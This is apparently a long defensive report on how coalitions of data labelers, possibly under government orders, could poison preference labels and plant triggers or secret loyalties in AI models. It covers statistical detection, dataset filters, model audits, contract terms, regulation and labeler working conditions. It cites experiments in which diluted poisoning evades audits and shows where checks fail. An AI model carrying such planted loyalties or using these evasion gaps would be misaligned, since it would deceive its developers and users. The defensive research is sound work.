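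Ghafouri and colleagues prefer to test whether labelers agree with themselves. A vendor can repeat an item weeks later, reword it, or show the two answers in the opposite order. Each repetition requires one more judgment. People who reverse themselves probably had no real preference, and the team suggests excluding them or giving their labels less weight. But a labeler under orders is likely to be very consistent, so these tests would probably miss them. The team's own example of what the tests can't find is someone who always reads "helpful" to mean "informative".

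Strict consistency rules could help a coalition. If it makes up 5% of a pool and the vendor drops the less consistent half of the honest labelers, its share of the pool rises to 9.5%. If three labelers judge each item, the majority decides, and the honest labelers agree with each other, the coalition would then decide 2.5% of the items instead of 0.7%.

### Second reviewers and the spam at Scale AI

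A reviewer checks finished work and corrects or rejects it. If reviewers redo each task, checking everything roughly doubles the cost, so vendors often check only a sample. Reviewers are the best defense against false demonstrations and rubrics, but they can do little about a preference label given without an explanation. One reviewer under government orders can also change the work of many honest workers.

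A well-known failure of review occurred in Scale AI's work for Google. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, relays an investigation by Inc. magazine, which obtained internal documents and interviewed former contractors. The project, called "Bulba Experts", was supposed to be staffed by specialists in each field. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded it with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Former contractors said that many of the spammers still got paid.

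Several of Scale's checks failed together. A former manager who reviewed and approved contributors' work for Scale's platform Remotasks told Inc. that there were no background checks and that nobody verified the degrees clients had asked for. Some people Scale had caught came back using a VPN, which hides a computer's location. There were too few reviewers, and the manager recalled that the team assigning workers once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's group. Scale's remedies were crude. Memos called for refusing or removing contributors from Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya, Venezuela and other countries, and supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect text written by ChatGPT. Such country bans may also have led some workers to rent accounts, which would have made Scale's records of their locations less accurate.

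A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers." Both accounts could be partly true, since Scale might have paid for a great deal of spam and still removed most of it before delivery. It is not known how much spam reached Google's training data.

The case is strong evidence that a large vendor's checks can fail for a year on a major client's project. Any reader can recognize gibberish, so a vendor with too few reviewers to stop it could hardly have noticed a slight slant in well-written answers. People under a government's orders could have joined as easily as the spammers did, and with better support, since *AI Integrity* describes states as having very high technical ability and few limits on their budgets.

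Scale's failure to stop spammers in 2023 and 2024 is much weaker evidence that a coalition could have changed Google's models. Spammers' errors largely cancel out, but a coalition has to push labels in one direction, and a statistical check can look for that pattern even when each label seems reasonable. Scale may also have better controls now.

### Estimating each labeler's reliability

A majority vote counts a careful labeler and a careless one equally. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that weights labelers by reliability without needing to know the right answers. It first treats the majority's answer to each item as correct. It then estimates how often each labeler errs, works out the answers again with more weight for the reliable labelers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The method takes very little computation, but it needs a fair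 number of labels from each labeler, on items that others have also judged.

In the simplest version, a labeler who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). Someone who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20 and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% labeler outvotes five 60% labelers. This works well for reducing the influence of spammers, whose answers are little better than chance.

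The method assumes that labelers make errors independently of one another. If three people who are each right 73% of the time agree on an answer, it multiplies their odds and calculates a 95% chance that the answer is right. If all three were following the same instruction, their agreement counts as only one opinion, and the true chance is at most 73%. A coalition deliberately breaks this assumption, but an honest office can also break it when a supervisor explains a guideline badly.

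Weighting labelers by their estimated reliability can also help a coalition. Suppose one member labels 90% of ordinary tasks correctly, and two honest labelers each get 73% right. Her weight is 2.20 and their combined weight is 1.99, so she outvotes them both on a comparison about a disputed border. The developer can reduce this risk by estimating reliability separately for each subject. That fails when the coalition supplies most of the labels on a subject, because the method then treats the coalition's answers as correct and lowers the weights of the honest labelers who contradict them.

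### Searching for groups that err together

Suppose a labeler judges 500 comparisons and reverses her honest answer on 10 of them, or 2%. Honest labelers on the project disagree with the majority 25% of the time. Each reversal raises her chance of disagreeing on that comparison from 25% to 75%, so her expected disagreement rate rises by 0.02 × 0.50, or 1 percentage point, to 26%. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such a rate, is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 500), or about 1.9 points, so a rate of 26% looks normal.

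If 100 labelers do the same, together they produce 50,000 labels. The standard error of their combined rate is about 0.19 points, so the 1-point rise is more than five standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. A developer that fails to detect any individual member of a coalition can therefore still detect the group, provided it analyzes the right people together.

The number of labels needed depends heavily on how often honest labelers disagree. The table shows how many labels a group must supply before reversing 2% of them raises its disagreement rate by four standard errors.

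| Honest disagreement with the majority | Rise from reversing 2% of labels | Labels needed | Labelers with 500 labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 points | about 2,300 | 5 |
| 25% | 1.0 point | 30,000 | 60 |
| 35% | 0.6 points | about 101,000 | about 200 |
| 45% | 0.2 points | 990,000 | about 2,000 |

If spammers raise the ordinary disagreement rate from 25% to 35%, a developer needs more than three times as much data to find the same coalition. So a vendor that removes careless workers also makes careful fraud easier to detect. The check is almost useless on subjects where honest people split nearly evenly, which are often the subjects a government cares about.

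The calculation also assumes that honest groups have the same disagreement rate, which they won't. If individual honest labelers' true rates typically differ by 5 points, the average of 100 people varies by about 0.5 points, so a 1-point rise is only about twice the normal variation. Collecting more labels per person wouldn't reduce this variation. Differences between vendors' training or countries' habits could be larger.

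Sorting labels by subject avoids most of this problem. Suppose the 10 reversed labels were all among 20 comparisons about the same border. Reversing half of her answers there raises the labeler's expected disagreement rate on that subject from 25% to 50%. With only 20 comparisons, the standard error is 9.7 points, which makes her record suspicious but not conclusive. For 100 such labelers combined, it is just under 1 point, so the 25-point rise is unmistakable. The developer can also check whether these labelers agree with the majority on recipes and spreadsheets but disagree with it on one topic.

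Each way of grouping labelers suits a different route into the workforce:

- Country, and separately citizenship where the vendor may record it, for labelers whose own government has given them orders or frightened them.
- Vendor, office and supervisor, for a manager who has changed the instructions or a reviewer who corrects everything one way.
- Sign-up date, for accounts that one operator opened in a short time.

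A developer should break each of these down by subject and by language. Checking many combinations produces false alarms, however. With 50 countries and 20 subjects there are 1,000 groups, and if the developer investigates every group more than two standard errors above normal, about 23 honest ones will be flagged by chance. At four standard errors, the chance of flagging even one is about 3%. A sensible procedure uses a high threshold for accusations and a lower one for deciding which groups' work to have judged again.

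These calculations assume that the majority of labelers are honest. If labelers in one country supply most of the judgments on their own history, the coalition is the majority, and its members' disagreement rate falls. The developer then has to get a second judgment on a sample of the comparisons from qualified people outside the country, such as emigrants or academics who speak the language. If an outside panel usually agrees with the original labels 75% of the time, 55% agreement on 200 comparisons would be more than six standard errors below normal.

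To find a coalition whose members live in many countries and signed up at different times, a developer would look for pairs of labelers who depart from the majority on the same items more often than chance predicts. Two labelers who each disagree with the majority 25% of the time should do so together on about 6% of shared items, and somewhat more on difficult ones. This check requires labelers to have items in common, but in Nvidia's preference data, two randomly chosen labelers had only about a 1% chance of ever judging the same comparison, assuming random assignment and equal work. Having all 6,400 labelers judge the same 20 extra comparisons would have added 128,000 judgments, about as many as the dataset needed at three per comparison. A panel of 25 specialists would need far fewer extra judgments.

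Ghafouri and colleagues mention another tool from survey research, differential item functioning analysis, as a way to find people who understand a question differently. It matches people from two groups who answer most questions alike, then finds the questions on which the groups still differ. A developer could use it to find the subjects on which labelers in one country differ from otherwise similar labelers abroad. It can't show whether they differ because of an order, fear or sincere belief, but a developer that only wants to keep a slant out of its model may not need to know.

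These searches require data that is often missing from label datasets. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets available for study often include timestamps, less reliably include labelers' account numbers, and usually lack detailed records of who received which tasks. Without account numbers, a developer can't run any of the group checks.

### Filters on the finished dataset

A developer can check finished labels for suspicious items without knowing who produced them. Wu and colleagues tried three such defenses against their attack on a reward model for language, in which 0.3% of the labels were false. The first removes comparisons whose features are statistical outliers. The second trains a reward model, discards the comparisons that fit it worst (1.5 times as many as there were false labels) and trains a new one. The third, called ALIBI, adds random noise to limit the influence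 of any one label and then corrects for the noise. None significantly affected the attack. They did not test a fourth defense because it required too much repeated training for a language model.

ALIBI did better on Amazon product recommendations. With 10% of the labels poisoned, it cut the success rate from 100% to about 60% for attacks that promoted a product, and to about 40% for attacks that demoted one. The filters probably failed on language because the attack flipped labels on many nearly identical answers. Those false labels agreed with one another, so the reward model learned them and they no longer looked odd.

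Removing labels that don't fit the rest can also make a model less safe. Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer, then tried dropping the 5% of comparisons with the highest training error. The answers became shorter again, but the model gave more harmful ones. Honest labels that contradict the general pattern also have high training error, and some of them probably taught the model about less obvious safety cases.

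*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a way to limit the damage from false labels without identifying them. It starts from a simplified form of direct preference optimization (DPO) in which fixed features describe each answer and training changes only the weights on those features. Flipping a comparison's label then shifts the training signal by β × |v|, where v is the difference between the two answers' features, |v| is its length and β is a DPO setting. This amount is the same whichever answer the labeler chose, so the developer can calculate it for every comparison before training. The paper's method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons that could do the most damage if their labels were false, where K is the largest number of false labels the developer expects. A softer version keeps every comparison but gives the most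 influential ones less weight.

Suppose K is 100 in a dataset of 10,000. Flipping any of the 100 most influential comparisons would shift the signal by 2, and flipping any other would shift it by at most 0.5. Without a defense, the worst attack shifts the average by 100 × 2 / 10,000, or 0.020. After trimming, it can shift the average by only 100 × 0.5 / 9,900, or 0.005. But trimming also removes 100 comparisons that may have been honest, and by the paper's formula this loss could shift the average by up to 0.025.

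The guaranteed total, 0.030, is therefore worse than the worst attack with no defense. This holds for any numbers, because the formula assumes that the deleted comparisons all shift the model in the same direction. In practice many would cancel out and the real loss could be far smaller, so only experiments can show whether trimming helps. Yang and colleagues tested it on three public datasets and found that it helps most when the false labels are concentrated on the most influential comparisons. That pattern fits an intruder who has the whole dataset much better than a coalition with randomly assigned tasks. Their guarantees also cover only the simplified form of DPO, and they call their tests on more realistic models preliminary.

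Filters for written examples have a mixed record. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text, and a language model that judged each example's quality, on data that included poisoned examples from crowd contributors. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which were ordinary, harmless-looking questions and answers on the dataset's own subject and so had little for the filters to detect.

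Lamerton and Roger had more success using a language model to read the data. They mixed poisoned conversations, which taught their models a secret loyalty, into ordinary ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated 100 random conversations from each mixture for concern on a scale of 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, 3 of 5 were, and at 3.125%, 1 of 3 was.

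These counts are tiny, but they give a rough idea of how the method might scale. Across the three mixtures, the monitor gave the top rating to about 41% of the poisoned conversations and 2% of the ordinary ones. If those rates held in a dataset of a million conversations, 1,000 of them poisoned, about one in 54 top-rated conversations would be poisoned. To have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned conversation, a person would have to read about 160 top-rated ones, and the monitor would have to rate some 7,300 conversations to produce them. Without the monitor, the person would have to read about 3,000.

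The poisoned conversations encouraged violence and sabotage, which would alarm any reader, so they were easier for the monitor to catch than a polite omission about a border would be. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers can write training data that looks innocent and still changes a model. The monitor is cheap enough to use on everything, but a clean result is much stronger evidence against obvious poisoning than against a subtle slant.

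### Tests of the trained model

Developers routinely test new models for ability and safety, but many of the poisoned models in earlier experiments would have passed these tests because they behaved normally on ordinary prompts. Tests aimed at a particular slant are much better at detecting it. Suppose a developer asks each new version of its model 400 questions about a disputed border and counts how many answers mention the court ruling. A fall from 60% to 50% between versions would be nearly three standard errors. The test costs very little and can cover dozens of subjects in several languages.

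A fall like that doesn't show where the slant came from, since the developer may also have changed its web data or its instructions. To find out, the developer can train two small models, one on all its data and the other on everything except the labels from one country or vendor, then compare their answers. Training a model on that group's labels alone could miss planted behavior that depends on the honest data around it. The developer should also repeat each run several times, because chance can affect whether the behavior appears.

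A hidden behavior is much harder to find. Lamerton and Roger audited their secretly loyal models at five levels of auditor knowledge. At the first level, the auditor knew only that a model might have a hidden aim. At the second, the auditor knew that it might be secretly loyal to someone. The third level added the circumstances that set off the loyalty, the fourth added the politician's name but not the circumstances, and at the fifth the auditor knew everything. The auditors used five methods, which included asking the models directly, writing the opening words of an answer or of private notes for the models to continue, and having the models write both sides of a conversation. Each method produced 30 answers per model and level.

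None of the methods found the loyalty at the first three levels. At the fourth, the best method found it in 17% of answers, or 5 of 30. A person checked every hit by hand and the models without loyalty training produced none, so even a few hits are informative. Over all five methods, the loyalty showed up in about 7, 5 and 9 of 150 answers from the models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, respectively. An auditor who guesses the right beneficiary therefore has a real chance of finding something to investigate.

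That chance nearly vanished when the team diluted the poisoned data with ordinary conversations, which is closer to what labelers could achieve. Models trained on the diluted data still encouraged violence or sabotage in 55% to 65% of the conversations that met the conditions. But at the fourth level they revealed the behavior in at most one of 150 answers. When an automated auditor that knew everything held 20 conversations with each model, the behavior appeared in three conversations with one model and none with the other two.

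*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, cites such models as proof that secret loyalties can already evade audits that only question a model. It argues that auditors can still test for these loyalties, because a loyal model has to favor a particular person or organization. Lamerton and Roger suggest comparing how a model treats many possible beneficiaries in many situations, but they warn that the number of conversations needed rises quickly. Testing 500 beneficiaries in 50 situations, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 500,000 conversations.

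A developer worried about its labelers can use a much shorter list. If its inventory shows that ten governments have authority over many of its labelers, the same search takes 10,000 conversations, which a large developer could automate. The results with the diluted models suggest that this search could still miss a narrow loyalty, because the auditor has to create almost exactly the right circumstances to reveal it. The search would be more likely to find a loyalty that affected many kinds of conversation.

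Auditors also find a planted bias more easily when the model states it in its written reasoning. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models that answered medical questions and let an AI agent question each model for up to 15 turns. The more often a model stated the bias in its reasoning when it gave the biased answer, the more often the agent found the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. A developer should therefore read the reasoning as well as the answers. A slant that comes from labels on finished answers may never appear in the reasoning, though nobody seems to have tested that.

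Looking inside a model may work better than questioning it. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which simple classifiers, trained on a model's internal activity, detected planted triggers, and other work in which analysis of internal features recovered a hidden aim that direct questioning never revealed. They didn't try either method on their own models, so it is unknown whether these methods would expose a secret loyalty. Only the developer, or someone it trusts with the model's parameters, can run such tests.

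Forethought guessed in January 2026 that auditors could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models by questioning them. The experiment that followed in May makes this look too optimistic for a narrow loyalty, though Forethought had in mind a model that pursues a hidden goal all the time, which would give auditors far more chances to notice it. Forethought also proposes research on removing a trigger without knowing what it is. For example, developers could plant several other triggers and train them out, hoping that the unknown one disappears too, but nobody has shown that this works.

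Two of Forethought's other suggestions don't depend on such research. A developer can keep the details of its audits secret from most of its staff, so that an attacker can't practice against the audits. It can also keep a tamper-evident record of all its training data. If a model later behaves strangely on one subject, investigators could use that record to find all the labels on the subject, the accounts that supplied them and the other items those accounts judged.

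## Choosing suppliers and setting rules for them

A contract can require a vendor to keep and hand over the records a developer needs to search for a coalition, and it can set rules that reduce a coalition's influence. Some of these rules rely heavily on the vendor's honesty. For example, a promise to report a change of owner offers little protection if a security service has told the owner to keep quiet. But a developer can send the same items to two vendors without trusting either.

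### Terms for the contract

| Term | What it costs | What it makes harder | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named subcontractors, each with the developer's approval | Slower hiring, and the vendor has to reveal how it recruits | Passing work to an unknown firm or country | A named firm whose managers follow a government's orders |
| A record for each label of the account, country, time, reviewer and version of the instructions | Little storage, but more personal data to protect | Hiding a group's labels once somebody suspects the group | An account that someone else is using |
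| Limits on how much of one subject a person, site or country may label | Sorting tasks by subject and finding qualified people elsewhere | Claiming all the tasks on a subject, or giving orders to one office or country | Rented accounts in several countries |
| The same items sent to two vendors | Paying twice for the shared items | Orders to one vendor's managers, or a break-in there | A government with authority over labelers at both |
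| Signed and versioned instructions | Slower corrections | Editing the instructions unnoticed | A supervisor's spoken advice |
| Notice of breaches and ownership changes | Legal work and perhaps a higher price | Using stolen passwords or a new stake in the vendor for long | Intrusions nobody noticed, and orders the vendor must keep secret |

The chain of subcontractors can be long. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites the Dutch research group SOMO, which found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work. Some contracts pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. The clause should therefore bind every firm in the chain to the same terms.

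The developer also has to test whether the vendor keeps its promises. Mondaq's *The DOJ Bulk Data Security Program*, an article about American data security rules, warns that a contract may deny a vendor access to data while "an offshore subprocessor two tiers down the chain" still has it. It argues that companies should be able to prove who had access to the data 18 months earlier. A developer that found a slant in its model would need similar proof of who could have changed the labels while the vendor stored them.

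Limiting how many comparisons each person may judge on a subject probably does the most to weaken a coalition. In the earlier example of 186 comparisons about a disputed territory, two people who claimed the tasks early could reverse all the results with 372 false labels. If each person could judge at most five comparisons on that territory, the same attack would take 75 people.

A limit by country can go further. Suppose three people judge each comparison, the majority decides, and no two of the three may work in the same country. Labelers in any one country then have one vote in three, so they can't overrule the other two when those agree, though they can still decide the result when those disagree. The rule would cut mainland China's share of the Chinese judgments in Nvidia's preference data from an estimated 43% to a third. At three judgments per comparison, about 700 of roughly 7,300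 judgments would move to Chinese speakers elsewhere. The rule would be harder to follow for Polish, because people outside Poland would have to supply two of every three judgments, about 350 in all.

The developer needs to send only a sample of items to a second vendor, whereas sending all of them would double the bill. Two hundred shared comparisons on each of 20 sensitive subjects come to 4,000, which adds 4% to an order of 100,000. The vendors shouldn't know which items they share. They also shouldn't use the same labelers, though this is hard to guarantee because many labelers work for several platforms. Even honest vendors will disagree somewhat because they train their labelers differently, so the developer should look for subjects on which the two vendors disagree much more than usual.

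Signing protects labels and instructions against later changes. When a labeler submits an answer, the software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and sends it straight to the developer. The developer recalculates the code when the vendor delivers the data. If the codes don't match, someone has changed the label since the labeler submitted it. The software can also block instructions whose code doesn't match the version the developer approved. Signing doesn't catch a labeler who deliberately submits a false label, because that label gets a valid code too.

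Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sees another use for data that nobody can secretly alter. The developer could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehavior, since any trigger in the data would set off the planted behavior. He concedes that this would take a lot of computing, and that the developer may need to know which kind of misbehavior to look for. It would also miss a trigger that the data doesn't contain. For example, he describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the good Terminator of the second film, and the model took on the evil Terminator's goals when told the year was 1984.

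Several of these terms are easier to enforce if labelers work on the developer's own software, because the developer then holds the records and instructions. Mercor has said that many of its customers already set it up this way. A Kenyan worker who trained Meta's systems through Sama told Arends that everything except some of the time tracking ran on Meta's software. But the developer has to build and protect that software, and it has to handle personal data about people it doesn't employ.

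The contract should set a deadline for reporting breaches. Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that upcoming American rules will give government contractors 72 hours to report a breach of "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive government data below the level of secret. Ordinary training labels aren't in that category, but a developer could copy the deadline. Mercor sent its contractors a letter 87 days after the intruder's last confirmed access, although Meta knew enough to pause its projects by April. Early notice lets a developer hold back recently delivered labels until it knows whether anyone changed them.

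### Excluding countries

A developer could refuse labels from certain countries. This would stop a government from changing the model by giving orders to labelers who work on its territory under their own names. It would also remove the bias that fear of the law can cause without any order. It would not cover emigrants whose families the government can still pressure.

Traded accounts weaken such a rule, and the rule may encourage the trade. The six Kenyans who offered to work on AlgorithmWatch's invented account all said they could get around location blocks. The reporters suggest that so many of these workers are Kenyan because Remotasks operated there on a large scale until March 2024. When it closed, its workers lost the legitimate way to sell their skills.

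Suppose a developer excludes a country with 1,000 labelers, and 100 of them return on accounts registered in Canada. That country's government can now reach a tenth as many labelers, but any check that compares labelers by country will count those 100 as Canadians.

Excluding a country can also replace one slant with another. If Nvidia had dropped mainland China, Taiwan's share of the Chinese judgments would have risen from about 20% to 35%, assuming labelers in Taiwan judged only Chinese text. People in Taiwan are not neutral about Taiwan's status either. Developers also increasingly need labelers for less common languages, AFP reports. For some of these languages, a ban would remove most of the qualified people.

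Price is a much smaller obstacle for a large developer than for a small one, such as a university. If four people judged each of Nvidia's 40,476 comparisons, and each person judged four an hour, the work would take about 40,000 hours. Paying everyone $30 an hour instead of $5 would add about $1 million, roughly a thousandth of what each leading developer spends on data companies in a year.

Hovde gives a strategic reason against broad bans. If Indian vendors keep growing, she would rather the United States were a more important customer to them than China, because the United States could then push them to improve security and discourage them from sharing sensitive data with Beijing.

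Excluding a country's workers makes most sense for tasks such as writing code and the prompts that go with it, where a planted trigger could do serious damage and exclusion would cost the developer money without reducing the model's language coverage. For political subjects in a country's own language, limiting each country's share of the work and having people elsewhere review it seem better than a ban.

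### What governments can do

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments in American companies. Hovde proposes requiring foreign investors to notify CFIUS before they invest in an American labeling company. She thinks that covering every such company would take a rule change, but that guidance would probably be enough for vendors whose data trains models in areas relevant to national security or critical infrastructure. Reviewers would consider how sensitive the vendor's datasets are, whether it works with leading developers, and whether the investor has ties to competitor countries.

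This kind of review would help only with foreign ownership of American vendors. It would not have covered Meta's stake in Scale AI, because Meta is American, and it most likely would not have covered the Bezos investment in Toloka, because American money went into a Dutch company. It also does not cover labelers or the managers who instruct them.

The Commerce Department's powers over foreign information and communications technology and services (ICTS) come closer to covering purchased labels because they concern what American companies buy. Hovde wants the department to use them against labeling companies controlled by a competitor country if those companies become prominent in the American market. She considers data for industrial production, critical infrastructure and national security the most important cases. Her proposal depends on who controls the vendor, so it would probably not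 cover an American vendor with labelers in China.

The Justice Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024), already in force, prohibits or restricts deals that give certain countries access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. It protects data leaving the United States, not labels coming in. *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a guide for researchers at the CU Anschutz medical campus in Colorado, lists the six countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The list leaves out India, Egypt and Kenya, where many labelers live.

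The Code of Federal Regulations' *Covered data transaction* (2025) includes an example in which an American company gets access to data that a person tied to one of the six countries already holds. The rule doesn't cover that deal, because the foreign side gains no access to data. By the same reasoning, it doesn't stop a developer from buying finished labels from a firm in Shanghai, since the labels go from the firm to the developer.

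The rule may still cover the tasks that a developer sends out if they contain real users' information. The National Law Review's *Data Left on the Cutting Room Floor* gives thresholds of more than 100,000 Americans for personal identifiers and more than 10,000 for financial data, counted over 12 months, and notes that anonymized data still counts. The 8,063 multilingual comparisons in Nvidia's data would stay below both thresholds even if each comparison contained a different American's details. An order for labels on 50,000 real chats about customers' bank accounts would exceed the threshold for financial data.

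Above the thresholds, a company may hire vendors or employees with ties to the six countries only if it meets federal security requirements, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. The firm also cites an example in which a company may not license a chatbot to such people because they could use it to access the training data. Labelers who test an unreleased model may have similar access, so a developer with labelers in these countries should take legal advice. But these requirements protect the data from the labelers, who could still return false labels.

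The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers directly. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents and give the model adequate cybersecurity protection. They must also document where their training data came from and how they selected it. These provisions don't mention labelers, but a developer would struggle to document where its preference labels came from without knowing which vendors supplied them. Article 15 names data poisoning, but it applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

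### The labelers' side

European law also limits how closely a vendor may watch its workers. On October 27, 2026, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The complaints concern tracking tools, repeated face checks and unanswered requests for personal data (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator leads the cases, and the four could reach different conclusions. None had ruled when Rijo wrote.

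The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers followed workers on Outlier and recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. Researchers from the French group DiPLab found that the recorded data was detailed enough to rebuild a work session as a video. Workers also had to send identity documents and videos of their faces to the verification company Persona, and noyb objects that the checks were repeated without explanation.

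Scale AI called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate". In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, it said that it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people correctly, and that workers consent to them. Some projects use a separate screen-recording tool, which workers switch on themselves. According to Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026), Outlier's terms from August 2026 provide for a screenshot about once a minute on those projects and warn that it may capture private messages.

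If regulators banned repeated face checks, vendors would lose one of their few defenses against rented accounts. The advertising trackers are harder to justify on security grounds. According to noyb, they passed workers' contact details and network addresses to companies including TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese. As Centrum.cz notes, sending the data doesn't prove that anyone used it to profile workers. But a vendor worried about governments recruiting its labelers would not share their contact details with advertisers.

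Storing identity data for a long time adds to the risk. Outlier's privacy policy lets it keep this data for up to two years after a worker last uses the service, according to Centrum.cz. A vendor could instead delete each video after the identity check and keep only the result and date, which is all a developer needs.

Contractors have made similar complaints in the United States. The lawsuits against Mercor accuse it of monitoring contractors' computers, sharing that data with clients, and using recorded job interviews to train AI models, according to PYMNTS. One suit claims it unlawfully shared background checks with partners. Mercor disputes the claims. A developer that demands detailed records from its vendors should expect to share the blame if the vendors collect too much.

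The unanswered requests for data also matter for security. Four workers asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and the complaints allege that none received an answer. If labelers could look up the labels filed under their own accounts, some would notice changes an intruder had made.

Labelers' advocates want better pay and more secure jobs for the workers' own sake, but both might also make bribery and account selling less attractive. The evidence is best for account selling, because the trade depends largely on Outlier paying different rates in different countries. If a vendor paid the same for the same work everywhere, labelers would have no reason to rent an account in a richer country, although people in countries the vendor excludes still would. Bonuses, however, can encourage account sharing. A DiPLab researcher told Reuters that Outlier offered $100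 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That leaves about seven minutes per task without any sleep, so a team sharing one account could earn the bonus far more easily than one person working honestly.

The evidence on bribery is much thinner, since none of these reports measured whether better-paid labelers refuse more bribes. Some arithmetic shows what might matter. Arends interviewed a Sama worker in Nairobi who earned about $230 a month before tax. Suppose a labeler with that job could earn half as much elsewhere and has a 10% chance of losing it if she takes a bribe.

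| Her situation | Expected loss from taking the bribe |
|---|---|
| $230 a month, three months left on the contract | about $35 |
| $230 a month, two years left | about $280 |
| $460 a month, two years left | about $830 |

A longer contract raises the price of a bribe eightfold here, and doubling the pay then triples that price. Even at the highest of these prices, a state could bribe 100 people for $83,000. Better conditions would therefore do more against account sellers and small-time middlemen than against a determined government, and they would do little for someone whose family the government threatens.

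Job security may help more by making labelers willing to speak up. In February 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that Sama's staff in Nairobi had been labeling private footage from Meta's camera glasses. The worker told Arends that managers then searched for whoever had talked to the journalists and threatened to "deal with" them. In April, Sama announced that it was laying off more than 1,000 people after Meta ended the work. Staff who have seen this happen are unlikely to report a strange instruction about a disputed border. A developer could let labelers report such instructions to it directly and forbid its vendors to punish anyone who does.
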